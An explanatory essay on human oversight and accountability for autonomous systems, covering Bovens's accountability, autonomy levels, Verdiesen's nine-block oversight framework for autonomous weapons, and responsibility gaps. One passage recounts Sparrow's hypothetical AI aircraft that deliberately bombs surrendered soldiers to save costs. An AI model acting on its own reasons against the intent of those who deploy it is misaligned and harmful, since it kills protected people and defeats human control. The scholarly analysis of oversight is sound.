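# Comprehensive human oversight as a condition for accountability in autonomous systems

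## What are autonomy, human oversight and accountability?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses how to reach a goal set by people, without a person directing each step. Public agencies use such systems to assess benefit claims, banks use them to approve credit, and armed forces use them in weapons. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people monitor, question, correct or stop an automated system. One reason for oversight is that somebody should have to answer for any harm a system does. A school of thought that began in the debate on autonomous weapons holds that people can be held to account in this way only if oversight is comprehensive, meaning that it covers the technical, human and institutional layers of a system before, during and after its use. This does not necessarily mean that a person reviews every decision. Whether that view is right depends a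 good deal on what "autonomous", "oversight" and "answer for" mean, and people use all three terms loosely.

In an invented case, a city's welfare agency pays a housing benefit to a couple with two children. The agency runs a program that compares the income each household declares with the wages employers report and stops payment when the gap exceeds a set amount. In December the mother's employer files her wages twice by mistake. The program adds the two entries, which pushes the gap over the limit, and stops the January payment. No official looks at the file. The family receives a form letter, falls behind on the rent and phones the agency, where a clerk can see that the payment has stopped but not why.

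The duty to explain this might fall on the clerk, the manager who chose to run the program without review, the firm that wrote it or the minister in charge. It is also unclear who can demand the explanation and what happens to whoever gives a bad one.

### Accountability as a relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or an organisation. The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office.

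Account-giving normally has three stages. The actor tells the forum what it did and why, the forum questions the information or the conduct, and the forum then judges the conduct. The form letter in the benefit case barely reaches the first stage, since it reports an outcome without justifying it and gives the family nobody to question. Publishing the program's code and its income rule would not make the agency accountable either. Bovens regards transparency as a precondition for accountability, since it may give a forum material to examine but does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it.

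Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because that possibility distinguishes being accountable from providing information voluntarily. A forum that accepts the explanation may impose nothing. Bovens also prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but are often effective at getting wrongs put right. They can do this indirectly, by reporting to parliament, which puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the head of the agency.

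Bovens distinguishes at least five kinds of accountability by their forums, and the stopped payment could come before any of them.

- **Political.** Voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to civil servants, and accounts travel back up the same chain. The minister might have to tell parliament why the agency ran the program unsupervised, and could lose office over the answer.
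- **Legal.** A court would ask whether the law allowed the agency to stop the payment in this way. Bovens considers this the least ambiguous kind, because judges work from detailed standards.
- **Administrative.** Auditors, inspectors and ombudsmen supervise agencies from outside. An audit office might count how many other households lost money through duplicated wage records.
- **Professional.** Associations and disciplinary tribunals hold their members to a code of practice, as they do with doctors. This helps the family only if the people who built or ran the program belong to a profession with such a body.
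- **Social.** Interest groups, clients and the wider public demand explanations, as a tenants' association might here. Bovens leaves open whether this amounts to full accountability, since such groups often lack the means to pass judgement or impose anything.

Each forum applies its own criteria, so the agency might satisfy the auditors and lose in court. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Forums also face the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider can hardly tell who did what. A forum can respond by holding the organisation itself to account, which avoids having to identify individuals. It can make the minister or director answer for everyone. It can pick any member to answer for the whole, though Bovens finds this hard to reconcile with modern legal and moral practice. Or it can judge each person by their actual contribution,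 which Bovens thinks is the most morally adequate approach. This last approach also requires the most knowledge of what happened inside the organisation, and in the benefit case part of that happened inside a program.

### Blame, liability and duties in advance

Someone can demand an explanation from the manager without yet blaming the manager. In *Responsibility beyond Control*, the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Martin Sand (2023) distinguish several kinds of responsibility that are often treated as one, and ask how much control each requires.

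Blameworthiness requires the strongest link to what happened. A person is blameworthy for an outcome if it would be appropriate to blame them for it. Van de Poel and Sand hold that this requires guidance control, a term from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The action must come from the person's own capacity to respond to reasons, and the outcome must depend in the right way on the action. The person need not have been able to act otherwise. The clerk on the telephone had no such control over the January payment. The manager may have had it, if such errors were to be expected when nobody checked the program's work.

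Accountability, in the sense of an obligation to account for what happened, requires less. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of someone who suddenly slaps another person during a conversation. The victim may properly ask why, because a reasonable suspicion that the other person had control is enough to justify asking. If the answer is a medical condition that causes involuntary movements, blame would be out of place, but the question was still fair. Likewise, the family need not prove that the manager did wrong before demanding an account, and a good enough account might clear the manager.

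This moral sense of accountability requires less than Bovens's. The victim of the slap is owed an answer even if no one is there to judge it, whereas Bovens requires a forum and the possibility of consequences. A family that has a right to an explanation, but no institution that can compel one, has accountability only in the moral sense.

Liability is the obligation to put things right, by repair or compensation. Philosophers disagree about its basis. One view is that people are morally liable only for what they are to blame for, which van de Poel and Sand trace to H. L. A. Hart. Another, which they trace to Tony Honoré, is that having caused the harm can be enough. On this second view, the agency could owe the family the missed payment and the cost of the late rent even if every employee had behaved reasonably. Legal liability is a separate question that depends on the statute and the court.

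These three concern what has already happened. Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to see to it that something happens, in this case that families who qualify receive their money. Van de Poel and Sand draw on the political theorist Robert Goodin, who holds that "seeing to it" has at least three parts. The responsible person makes sure that a process exists to bring about the result, checks from time to time that it still works, and steps in to change it when it no longer does. A manager could do all this and still meet a freak error, while one who never checked anything would have failed in the duty even if, by luck, every payment arrived for years. These are duties of supervision, so forward-looking responsibility requires oversight well before anyone asks for an account.

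Distinguishing these senses matters for the responsibility gap, the worry that a machine could cause harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Even when no one can fairly be blamed, someone may still be accountable or liable.

### Autonomous about what, and from whom?

The manager might answer that the program acted autonomously. That statement is incomplete, like saying that a town is "to the north". The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, argued that autonomy is a relational concept. His later lecture, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), specifies the terms of the relation: X is autonomous from Y, in a given context, with regard to a given goal or action. The benefit program is autonomous from the clerk with regard to stopping payments, but not from the manager, who can switch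 it off, or from whoever wrote the income limit. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, extend the relation to resources, so that an agent depends on others for whatever it needs and cannot supply itself. The program depended on employers for its wage records, and the error came from those records.

The human-factors researchers Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues go further in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), calling the phrase "autonomous system" a misnomer. They point out that no machine or person is competent in every task and situation, while even a thermostat can seem autonomous if its task is narrow enough. They also divide autonomy into self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage by itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine's freedom does not always match its abilities. NASA gave its early Mars rovers less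 freedom than they could have handled because a mistake would have had such serious consequences. Giving a machine more freedom than its competence warrants is the error Bradshaw and colleagues call over-trust. The welfare agency made this error with a program that could not recognise a duplicated wage record.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Its central claim is that the developer decides how much autonomy a system has, and that this decision is separate from the system's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a simple one can have a great deal. When people say a system was too advanced to supervise, they are therefore describing, at least in part, a choice that someone made.

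Even when people describe a system as fully autonomous, its autonomy normally concerns means rather than goals. Castelfranchi separates "executive" autonomy, over how to carry out a task, from "motivational" autonomy, which is having goals of one's own. Engineers usually have only the first in mind. Totschnig (2019) observes in *Fully autonomous AI* that they take for granted that the goal is already fixed: a self-driving car has to get from one place to another safely and efficiently, and a weapon has to neutralise enemy combatants, and only those, in a chosen area. The highest of the five levels of autonomy that Feng and colleagues describe fits this pattern. Their example is an agent that answers a request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. It plans the research, finds data, writes code and works around obstacles without the user's help, but the user chose the subject.

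Philosophers since Kant have used autonomy in a stronger sense, to mean giving oneself the law by which one acts. Totschnig argues only that an artificial agent with a general understanding of the world might one day change its final goal. Many writers on the long-term risks of AI have denied this, arguing that abandoning a goal is a poor way to achieve it. Accountability for the systems at issue in disputes over welfare, credit or weapons does not depend on whether Totschnig is right, because people gave those systems their goals and a forum can ask those people why.

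The term "autonomous" does not yet have a settled meaning. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, Ferreira (2026) reserves it for agents over which nobody holds a mandate, meaning a revocable authorisation to act on someone's behalf. A coding agent that completes a task for a developer is "delegated" by this definition, however little the developer watches it. One advantage of this stricter vocabulary is that it identifies a responsible person in both cases. Ferreira assigns responsibility for a delegated agent to the holder of the mandate, and responsibility for an autonomous agent to its owner, who can shut it down.

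### Control and oversight

Control is the power to direct what someone or something does. People can exercise it long before anything happens. Bovens lists orders, directives, financial incentives and laws among its instruments. Accountability is one form of control, since officials tend to adjust their conduct when they expect to have to explain it. But many forms of control involve no explanation. For example, the agency's manager can control the program by raising the income threshold in its settings, without explaining the change to anyone.

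Oversight means watching what a system does and being able to act on what one sees. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, describes human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The paper concentrates on real-time oversight, when a person can still step in before a decision takes effect, but notes that oversight can also occur before deployment. In a wider sense, oversight also includes audits after the event.

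The welfare agency had plenty of control, since it set the threshold and could turn the program off, but it had almost no oversight, because nobody was looking at what the program did with individual families. An ombudsman who reads through the program's records and criticises the agency takes part in oversight but has hardly any direct control. A clerk who watched the program attentively all day without owing an account to anyone would provide oversight without accountability. In the debate over autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control" refers to the demand that a system respond to human reasons and that its acts be traceable to people who understood it.

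In an example similar to the family's case, the EDPS suggests that a program that assesses welfare claims should detect cases that do not fit its criteria, such as income records that conflict with what the claimant declared, and pass them to a human operator. With that arrangement, a clerk might have seen two identical wage entries in December, before the payment stopped.

### In the loop and on the loop

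A system has a human in the loop when a person approves each of its decisions before it takes effect. An email program that drafts replies works this way if it sends nothing until the user presses "send". A system has a human on the loop when it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Adaptive cruise control, for example, maintains the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver watches the road and can brake at any moment.

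Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight differ in what happens when the person does nothing. A clerk in the loop must approve each stop, so no payments are stopped while the clerk is at lunch. With a clerk on the loop, the system keeps stopping payments during lunch, and the clerk can later review the day's stopped payments on a screen and press a button to restore them. The agency in the invented case had arranged neither kind of oversight, and its clerk learned of the problem when the family called.

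Real systems often fall somewhere between having a human in the loop and having one on the loop. Of the five roles that Feng and colleagues give the user, the "approver" comes close to being in the loop, except that the agent asks for approval only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. The "observer" can follow a log of the agent's activity but can change its course only with an emergency off-switch. The observer is on the loop, but has less control than the driver of the car, who can correct the steering without stopping the engine. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential, which weakens the approver's position. The benefit program, for example, treated a duplicated wage record like any other case of excess income.

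## Why would oversight have to cover every layer and stage?

The case for comprehensive oversight comes mainly from research on weapons. *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024), a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology supported by the Royal Netherlands Army, restates and extends an argument that Verdiesen first published in 2020 with Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum. It uses a definition from two Dutch advisory bodies, under which an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention, based on preset criteria. A person decides to deploy the weapon, but nobody can stop the attack after launch.

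In Verdiesen's hypothetical scenario, an armed autonomous drone protects soldiers who are clearing a road of bombs. The drone detects movement behind a rock 300 metres from them, and its software identifies three people there as members of an opposing group who are aiming at the soldiers. The drone may attack only at a confidence level of 99%, which it has reached, so it fires. The Ministry of Defence reviews the attack and finds that the software's confidence was 100% for two people but only 97% for the third. An outside auditing committee then finds that the drone had applied the threshold to the group's average, which was exactly 99%, instead of to each person's score. The scenario leaves open whether the third person was a fighter.

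### The argument in steps

Verdiesen does not number her premises, but the argument has roughly this form:

1. People are accountable for what an autonomous weapon did only if they can explain it to a forum, in Bovens's sense of the word.
2. Nobody can explain what the weapon did without information about it. If its design makes that information impossible to retrieve, there is a *technical accountability gap*.
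3. The people who have to explain must be able to interpret the information. If operators lack the skill or knowledge, or have no motive to try, there is a *socio-technical accountability gap*, even if an expert could make sense of the same data.
4. Some institution must demand the explanation. If nothing presses operators, commanders and engineers to account for what they did, there is a *governance accountability gap*, however well they could have explained themselves.
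5. These conditions depend on one another, and on what people do at different times. Someone has to set the limits and create the forum in advance, the weapon's use has to leave evidence, and someone has to examine that evidence afterwards. A hole in one place weakens the rest.
6. Accountability therefore needs oversight of the machine, of the people who use it and of the institutions above them, before, during and after use.

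The road-clearing scenario illustrates the second, third and fourth premises. The reviewers could find the fault only because the drone had stored a separate score for each person. If the drone had recorded only that the group passed, they would have faced a technical gap.

A socio-technical gap is also plausible. Verdiesen asked a panel of experts from different backgrounds to discuss several versions of the scenario. A computer vision expert thought 99% confidence was too uncertain to rely on, while military participants without that training took the same figure as a sign that the system had become more reliable. An officer who interprets the figure as they did might see nothing in the record that needs explaining.

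As for governance, the fault was discovered because the ministry had a duty to review the attack and an outside committee examined the software. Verdiesen adds that such an institution protects people in the lower ranks, who may otherwise have to bear the consequences of decisions and omissions that were not theirs.

Verdiesen's accountability gaps concern whether anyone can and must give an account, so there would be no gap if a blameless commander fully explained the attack at the rock. They differ from the responsibility gap that many writers on autonomous weapons have in mind. Verdiesen points out that these writers often say "accountability" when they mean blame or criminal guilt.

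The second, third and fourth premises follow fairly directly from what it means to explain something to a forum, but they would allow patchy oversight consisting of a good data recorder, a competent officer and a court. The argument needs the fifth premise to conclude that oversight must cover every layer at every stage.

### The dispute over meaningful human control

The framework is partly a response to an older demand that weapons remain under meaningful human control. A British campaign group, Article 36, introduced the phrase in a 2013 report, and within a year it became a central theme of the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, found broad agreement on the ideal but no accepted definition of it.

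In 2015, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an early definition of meaningful human control. It required that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to be sure the attack is lawful, and that the weapon be properly designed and tested and its operators properly trained. Verdiesen objects that these requirements would apply just as well to any other weapon. Her larger objection is that such definitions cover almost exclusively one human controller and one machine, leaving out the organisation around the controller and anyone who might later ask the controller for an explanation.

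Santoni de Sio and his colleague Jeroen van den Hoven offered a deeper analysis in 2018. They proposed two conditions for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, among those who design it or interact with it, who has a proper technical and moral understanding of it.

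Liu and Xu explain that the tracking and tracing conditions both derive from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control, which van de Poel and Sand use as the test for blame. For machines, tracking adapts the requirement that an act respond to reasons, and tracing adapts the requirement that the capacity to respond be the person's own. Neither condition requires anyone to be at the controls when the machine acts.

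The drone at the rock seems to fail both tracking and tracing. The people who set the 99% threshold presumably did so to avoid killing someone the software might have mistaken for a fighter. That reason applies to each person separately, but the drone responded only to the average score, so tracking fails for the third person. Tracing would require somebody who knew that the software averaged its scores and understood what that meant for a person scored at 97%. If the programmers knew about the averaging and the commanders would have understood what it meant for that person, but nobody connected the two facts, tracing fails as well.

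In 2019 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio widened the idea further, arguing that a system can be under the control of several agents at once, including a company or a state. They ordered those agents by how distant their reasons are from the machine's behaviour. Verdiesen regards this as an improvement but still finds three faults with meaningful human control as a requirement. Different disciplines understand control differently, which makes the phrase confusing. Engineers and soldiers usually take control to include the power to cause or prevent an outcome directly, which nobody has over an autonomous weapon after launch. The literature also offers no consistent concept that people could use in practice. Her main point is that even the wider versions do not include institutions responsible for overseeing, discussing and verifying what the system did.

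Simeon Calvert, a transport researcher who also works at Delft, disputes that last point in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025), arguing that later work has at least partly dealt with it. In research on self-driving cars, for example, he and others count designers, regulators and society at large among those who exert control from a distance. That answers the charge that meaningful human control concerns only an operator and a machine.

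A regulator who sets a standard for self-driving cars influences how they behave, but this alone does not make the regulator a forum to which someone must explain a crash. The disagreement may come from the definition of accountability. Calvert attributes to Bovens the view that an agent is accountable to whoever can control it, but Bovens quotes that view from the political scientist Arthur Lupia to contest it. If Lupia were right, every additional controller would bring additional accountability. Under Bovens's definition, someone still has to ask questions and pass judgement, and the reply does not refute this part of the 2020 argument.

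### The nine blocks

Verdiesen takes her three layers from Jan van den Berg's model of cyberspace, each with its own idea of control. In the technical layer, control is a feedback loop, as in a thermostat that compares room temperature with its setting and corrects the difference. In the socio-technical layer, it is one agent's power to influence what another does, through means such as instructions or sanctions. In the governance layer, it is the supervision of those agents by institutions. She combines the layers with three phases of use to make a grid of nine blocks, then looks in the Dutch armed forces for an instrument that provides the control each block calls for.

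| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1. Mission mandate | 2. Targeting process | 3. Post-mission review |
| Socio-technical | 4. Rules of engagement | 5. Forward air control | 6. After-action report |
| Technical | 7. Weapon control status | 8. Guidance, in some weapons | 9. Battle damage assessment |

Before a mission, the UN or NATO issues a mandate (block 1), a political document that describes the mission's tasks but does not cover the use of particular weapons. The rules of engagement (block 4) state when soldiers may use force, and commanders also set the chain of command and the area in which each unit operates. They deliberate on the weapon's control status (block 7), which determines how much control people keep over it. The mandate shapes the rules of engagement, which limit the available control settings.

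During the mission, commanders plan attacks through the targeting process (block 2), a cycle of six steps. They start from their objectives, develop targets, analyse which means would suit them, decide and assign forces, plan and carry out the attack, and assess its effect. A forward air controller (block 5), who directs strikes from the air, can have more or less control over a weapon's release. Some guided missiles have a feedback mechanism (block 8), but most weapons are "fire and forget" and have none after launch.

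After an attack, the armed forces assess the damage (block 9), including damage they did not intend. This assessment feeds into an after-action report (block 6), which they must file each time they use a weapon. The report goes through the military police to the public prosecution service. When the mission is over, the government evaluates it for parliament (block 3) and publishes the evaluation online, with the rules of engagement and the number of times troops used their weapons. A second review sometimes follows five years later, but only if the government asks for one.

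After-action reports should inform the review for parliament, and that review should inform the next mandate. Verdiesen finds that the second step often does not happen. One likely reason is that the mandate comes from an international organisation while the review is national, and a single country cannot easily write its lessons into a document that many countries negotiate. Feedback works better at lower levels, where the armed forces control both the after-action reports and the rules of engagement, and commanders can adjust the rules in response to the reports.

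She proposes closing the loop for autonomous weapons through the legal reviews that some states carry out when they develop or acquire a new weapon. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires these reviews. At least nine countries have a review procedure, but the procedures differ and there is no international standard. She would like one, along with more frequent reviews of weapons that make their own choices.

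### The two gaps

When Verdiesen first filled in the grid from the academic literature, she left block 2 empty because she found institutions that supervise in advance and institutions that review afterwards, but none that monitors a weapon while it is in use. The Dutch targeting process only partly fills the block, because the armed forces run the process themselves and no independent institution monitors it. Soldiers who break military law may have to answer to a military court, but only after the weapon has been used.

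This governance gap predates autonomous weapons, since the targeting process has no independent monitor for conventional weapons either. Autonomy changes block 5. A forward air controller can withhold the release of a conventional weapon, but no operator controls the particular actions of an autonomous weapon, because it has executive autonomy in Castelfranchi's sense. For weapons that fit the Dutch definition, this follows almost automatically, because nobody can intervene after launch. For partially autonomous weapons, Verdiesen considers it an open question how well operators could supervise such complex and fast machines.

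She then traces how the empty blocks affect the rest of the grid. Without an institution that monitors the system during use, nobody outside the armed forces can make up for weak control by the operator. Without an independent record of what happened, nobody can confirm the conduct described in the after-action report. The review for parliament has the same weakness because it depends on those reports. This illustrates the fifth premise and shows how a gap in one column could spread to the next.

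### A drone that nobody can reach

In *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021) tried to fill both gaps in an especially difficult case. An unarmed military drone flies a surveillance mission by itself, and nobody can contact it in the air, perhaps because the enemy is jamming its signals or the communication network has failed.

Their solution uses the Glass Box method, which two of them helped develop in 2019. The method has two stages. In the interpretation stage, people turn a value into increasingly concrete norms until they reach one they can check. For a drone, the value of lawfulness means obeying the rules of the air, and one of those rules is to stay below a maximum height. Anyone with a record of the drone's altitude can check that. What counts as lawful depends on the setting, so people must reconsider the norms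 whenever they use the drone in a new place or for a new purpose. Verdiesen and colleagues see this reconsideration as a form of oversight in itself, because it forces the organisation to think about the risks of each deployment.

In the observation stage, people test whether the system has met the norms. Some tests are a simple yes or no and others need statistical analysis. The testers treat the drone as a "black box", looking only at its inputs and outputs and not at its internal logic. Verdiesen and colleagues explain that manufacturers often keep their software secret, and that the people who have to follow the checks may lack the technical knowledge to understand it. They add that norms can also apply to operators, so skipping a safety check would be a violation just as a wrong turn would.

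Their surveillance drone has to observe three norms:

- It must remain inside its area of operations.
- It must not cross a restricted operating zone.
- It must avoid an area where the enemy can interfere electronically.

Before the flight, the planners check that they have a map, that the weather is good enough for the camera, and that they know the boundaries of all three areas. If a boundary is missing, they request it. They then calculate a route that respects the boundaries and ask for approval. If the approving officer refuses, they must resolve the objection before they can request a drone. After the drone lands, people compare its actual path with the three boundaries and the planned route. If it crossed the restricted zone, they record this in a debriefing report, which can serve as evidence in a later review and as a lesson for the next flight.

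To see whether such a procedure could work, the researchers simulated it using coloured Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move from one state to another as events occur, and in the coloured version the tokens also carry data. In the drone model, a token moves on when a condition is met, such as a map being available. If the condition isn't met, the token enters a loop in which the planners try to fix the problem. In the evaluation part of the model, crossing the restricted zone adds an entry to the debriefing report.

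The simulation showed that people can set criteria before a flight and evaluate them afterwards without any knowledge of the drone's software. Verdiesen fairly calls it a "toy example", since the model covers only some of the steps of a real mission. She describes two ways to evaluate it, an automated analysis of every state the model can reach and a review by experts in military drones, but leaves both to future research. The example also skips the hardest part of the Glass Box method, deriving norms from values, because the three norms came ready-made from the Dutch Ministry of Defence. It is much harder to specify what proportionality would look like in a flight record than to draw a boundary on a map. Verdiesen later asked her expert panel which values matter in the use of autonomous weapons, and they named values including safety, proportionality and accountability, but she did not turn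 their answers into norms that anyone could check.

### Does a missing block defeat accountability?

Verdiesen claims that control in all three layers "may ensure solid controllability and accountability", and also that a framework of this kind is needed for anyone to be accountable. These claims need different support, because the first concerns whether comprehensive oversight is enough and the second whether it is necessary. No one has tested either claim empirically. Verdiesen improved the framework through interviews, presentations and discussions with academic, military and industry experts, but acknowledges that it still lacks rigorous validation. The argument rests on logic alone until someone compares how well accountability works with and without particular blocks.

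Some parts of oversight are logically indispensable. Without a forum, nobody is accountable in Bovens's sense, however good the records are. If nobody can find out what happened or make sense of it, a forum can still meet, but it has to ask about something else. It could ask a commander why the army chose a weapon that keeps no records, and the answer would be a real account of that decision. A gap in the technical layer may therefore shift accountability towards the people who bought or deployed the weapon, but the attack itself remains unexplained.

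It is harder to show that all nine blocks are necessary for accountability, and Verdiesen's own road-clearing scenario suggests they are not. No independent institution was watching when the drone fired, and no operator controlled its choice, so blocks 2 and 5 were both empty. The ministry and the auditors still traced the fault to the technical requirements, and whoever wrote or approved those requirements could then be held accountable. But the gaps removed any chance to stop the drone before it attacked a person who did not meet the threshold.

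A defender of the framework could reply that the scenario depends on luck. The drone kept good records, and the ministry examined them closely and let outsiders in. If the ministry had preferred to hide the fault, no independent witness could have contradicted it. This is a good reason to want someone in block 2, but it shows only that the gap makes accountability less reliable. Verdiesen claims no more than this when she writes that a missing oversight mechanism "may lead to deficiencies" in the other blocks and "could impede" responsibility afterwards. On the evidence so far, the fifth premise holds in its weaker form, which is that a missing block weakens accountability but defeats it only when it removes the last forum, the last usable evidence or the last person able to explain.

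It is also doubtful whether the Glass Box method closes the gaps during use. *Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework to Ensure Accountability over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2022) states that monitoring takes place in the governance layer while the system is deployed. Verdiesen and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot happen in the drone example, because the drone is out of contact. During the flight, nobody can see a violation or intervene.

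The dissertation places the example on the grid, but the "during" column contains activities from other times. Block 2 holds the coordinates of the three areas, which the planners set before take-off. Block 8 holds the comparison of the flight path with the norms, which people make by hand after landing. These checks are useful, but they only compensate for the lack of oversight during the flight. They also depend on the drone returning with a trustworthy record of where it went.

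Whether a workaround is acceptable depends on what can go wrong in the meantime. If an unarmed drone strays into a restricted zone, people who read the debriefing report the next day can often still do something about it. The same delay would not help the people behind the rock. Verdiesen and colleagues note that planners could also apply the norms during the flight wherever communication is possible. That would narrow the gap for many drones, but not for weapons that nobody can recall.

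The drone example raises two further difficulties. First, the checks are only as good as the norms. If the norm for the armed drone had been "an average confidence of 99% for the group", a checker would have reported full compliance. The reviewers found the problem because they looked beyond the written norm, at each person's score. Second, a black box reveals such scores only if its designers have built it to do so.

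The other concerns who answers to whom. When Verdiesen fills in the right-hand column for the surveillance flight, she makes the drone the actor and the mission debriefing the forum. A drone cannot justify its conduct or suffer consequences in Bovens's sense, and a debriefing within the armed forces is hardly an independent institution. Filling in the whole grid therefore does not guarantee accountability. Someone still has to name a person or an organisation as the actor, such as the officer who approved the flight, and make the forum independent enough to judge.

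### Every layer, every decision, every system

"Comprehensive" oversight could mean at least three things: oversight of every layer and phase of a given system, of every decision the system makes, or of every autonomous system in use. People who call for it do not always say which they mean, and the three would require very different amounts of resources.

The 2020 argument directly supports the first meaning, with the qualifications above. Its premises are about what is required to give an account, and these requirements arise in the machine, among its users and in the institutions around them.

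The argument doesn't require a person to review every decision. In the surveillance example, nobody reviews any of the drone's decisions as it makes them. Verdiesen and colleagues even allow checks at random intervals when a thorough check would delay operations. The Dutch after-action report comes closest to universal review, since the armed forces file one for every use of a weapon. But they file it afterwards, one report may cover many of the machine's choices, and armies use weapons far less often than a benefits agency makes decisions. An argument for human approval of each decision needs another premise, such as that the harm would be irreversible or that the person affected has a right to a human judgement.

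The argument does not show that every system needs such oversight either. Verdiesen applied the framework only to military drones and says it is unclear whether it would work for self-driving cars or in medicine. Calvert thinks the framework's close connection to weapons limits its use elsewhere, although he expects the three layers to be helpful for other technologies.

The layers fit the welfare agency whose program stopped a family's housing benefit over a duplicated wage record. Parliament and the ministry set the rules of entitlement, the manager chose the income limit, the program kept some record of the wages it added up, and an ombudsman could examine the case later. The agency's grid would have a gap in the middle, where no clerk was watching. But that fit does not mean the agency must fill all nine blocks for every program it runs, including the one that sorts its post. The premises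 cover what is necessary for someone to answer for what a system does, but not which systems someone must answer for.

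## Can anyone be held accountable without human oversight?

People who call for human oversight often claim that it is both necessary and sufficient for accountability. They argue that nobody can answer for a machine that no person supervises, and that someone can answer for it once an organisation has put a person in charge. Either claim could be true without the other. The case for necessity rests largely on the responsibility gap, which philosophers have debated for more than twenty years.

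### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the idea that responsibility requires control. People are responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes this control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects that.

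A machine that learns during use disrupts the usual way of assigning responsibility. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that changes its walk to save battery power. It learns that galloping reduces friction with the floor, gallops through an apartment and injures a child. The parents only switched it on, and the manufacturer never programmed the gallop. Such an error isn't necessarily a flaw in the product, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

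Supervision might restore control, but Matthias thinks it is often impossible. Some machines have information that the person watching them lacks, and others work too fast, like the software that coordinates 16 elevators in a 90-floor tower. Supervision can also defeat the purpose of the machine. He gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that lack an experienced pathologist, which nobody would need if an expert were available to check every diagnosis. Society must therefore either give up learning machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

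Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war. In his example, an aircraft directed by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. He considers three candidates for responsibility and rejects each of them:

- **The programmers.** If they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. The more the weapon learns from experience, the less they can predict or control it. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
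- **The commander.** An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, but a shell does not choose its target. If the weapon really does choose, the officer takes the blame for a decision that someone else could not have controlled either.
- **The machine.** Holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer that people would take seriously. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever have one.

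He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions but are too young to be responsible for them. He also goes further than Matthias, arguing that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so armies should not use weapons that make this impossible.

Sparrow grants that requiring human approval of every lethal decision would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to abandon this requirement as battles speed up and enemies attack the communication links. He also recognizes that approval might not be enough. A fighter pilot who fires at an icon marked as hostile relies on the software that marked it. If the software was wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible, even though the pilot made the final decision.

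### Four gaps

Both arguments are mainly about blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that blame is only one of at least four kinds of responsibility that can be lost. They sort gaps by the kind lost, whereas Verdiesen's three accountability gaps concern what stops people from giving an account.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
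|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it would be fair to blame | A car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People able to explain their reasons and actions to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with software |
| Public accountability | Officials able to explain their actions to a public forum | A government that bases decisions on a private company's system |
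| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Managers who consider only the technical benefits of a product |

Learning machines can widen all four gaps, but simpler systems can create them too. When an agency automates its work, discretion moves from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes contractors who could not or would not explain errors in the welfare systems they had built for some US states. The program that stopped a family's housing benefit only added up wages, but it could create the same gap.

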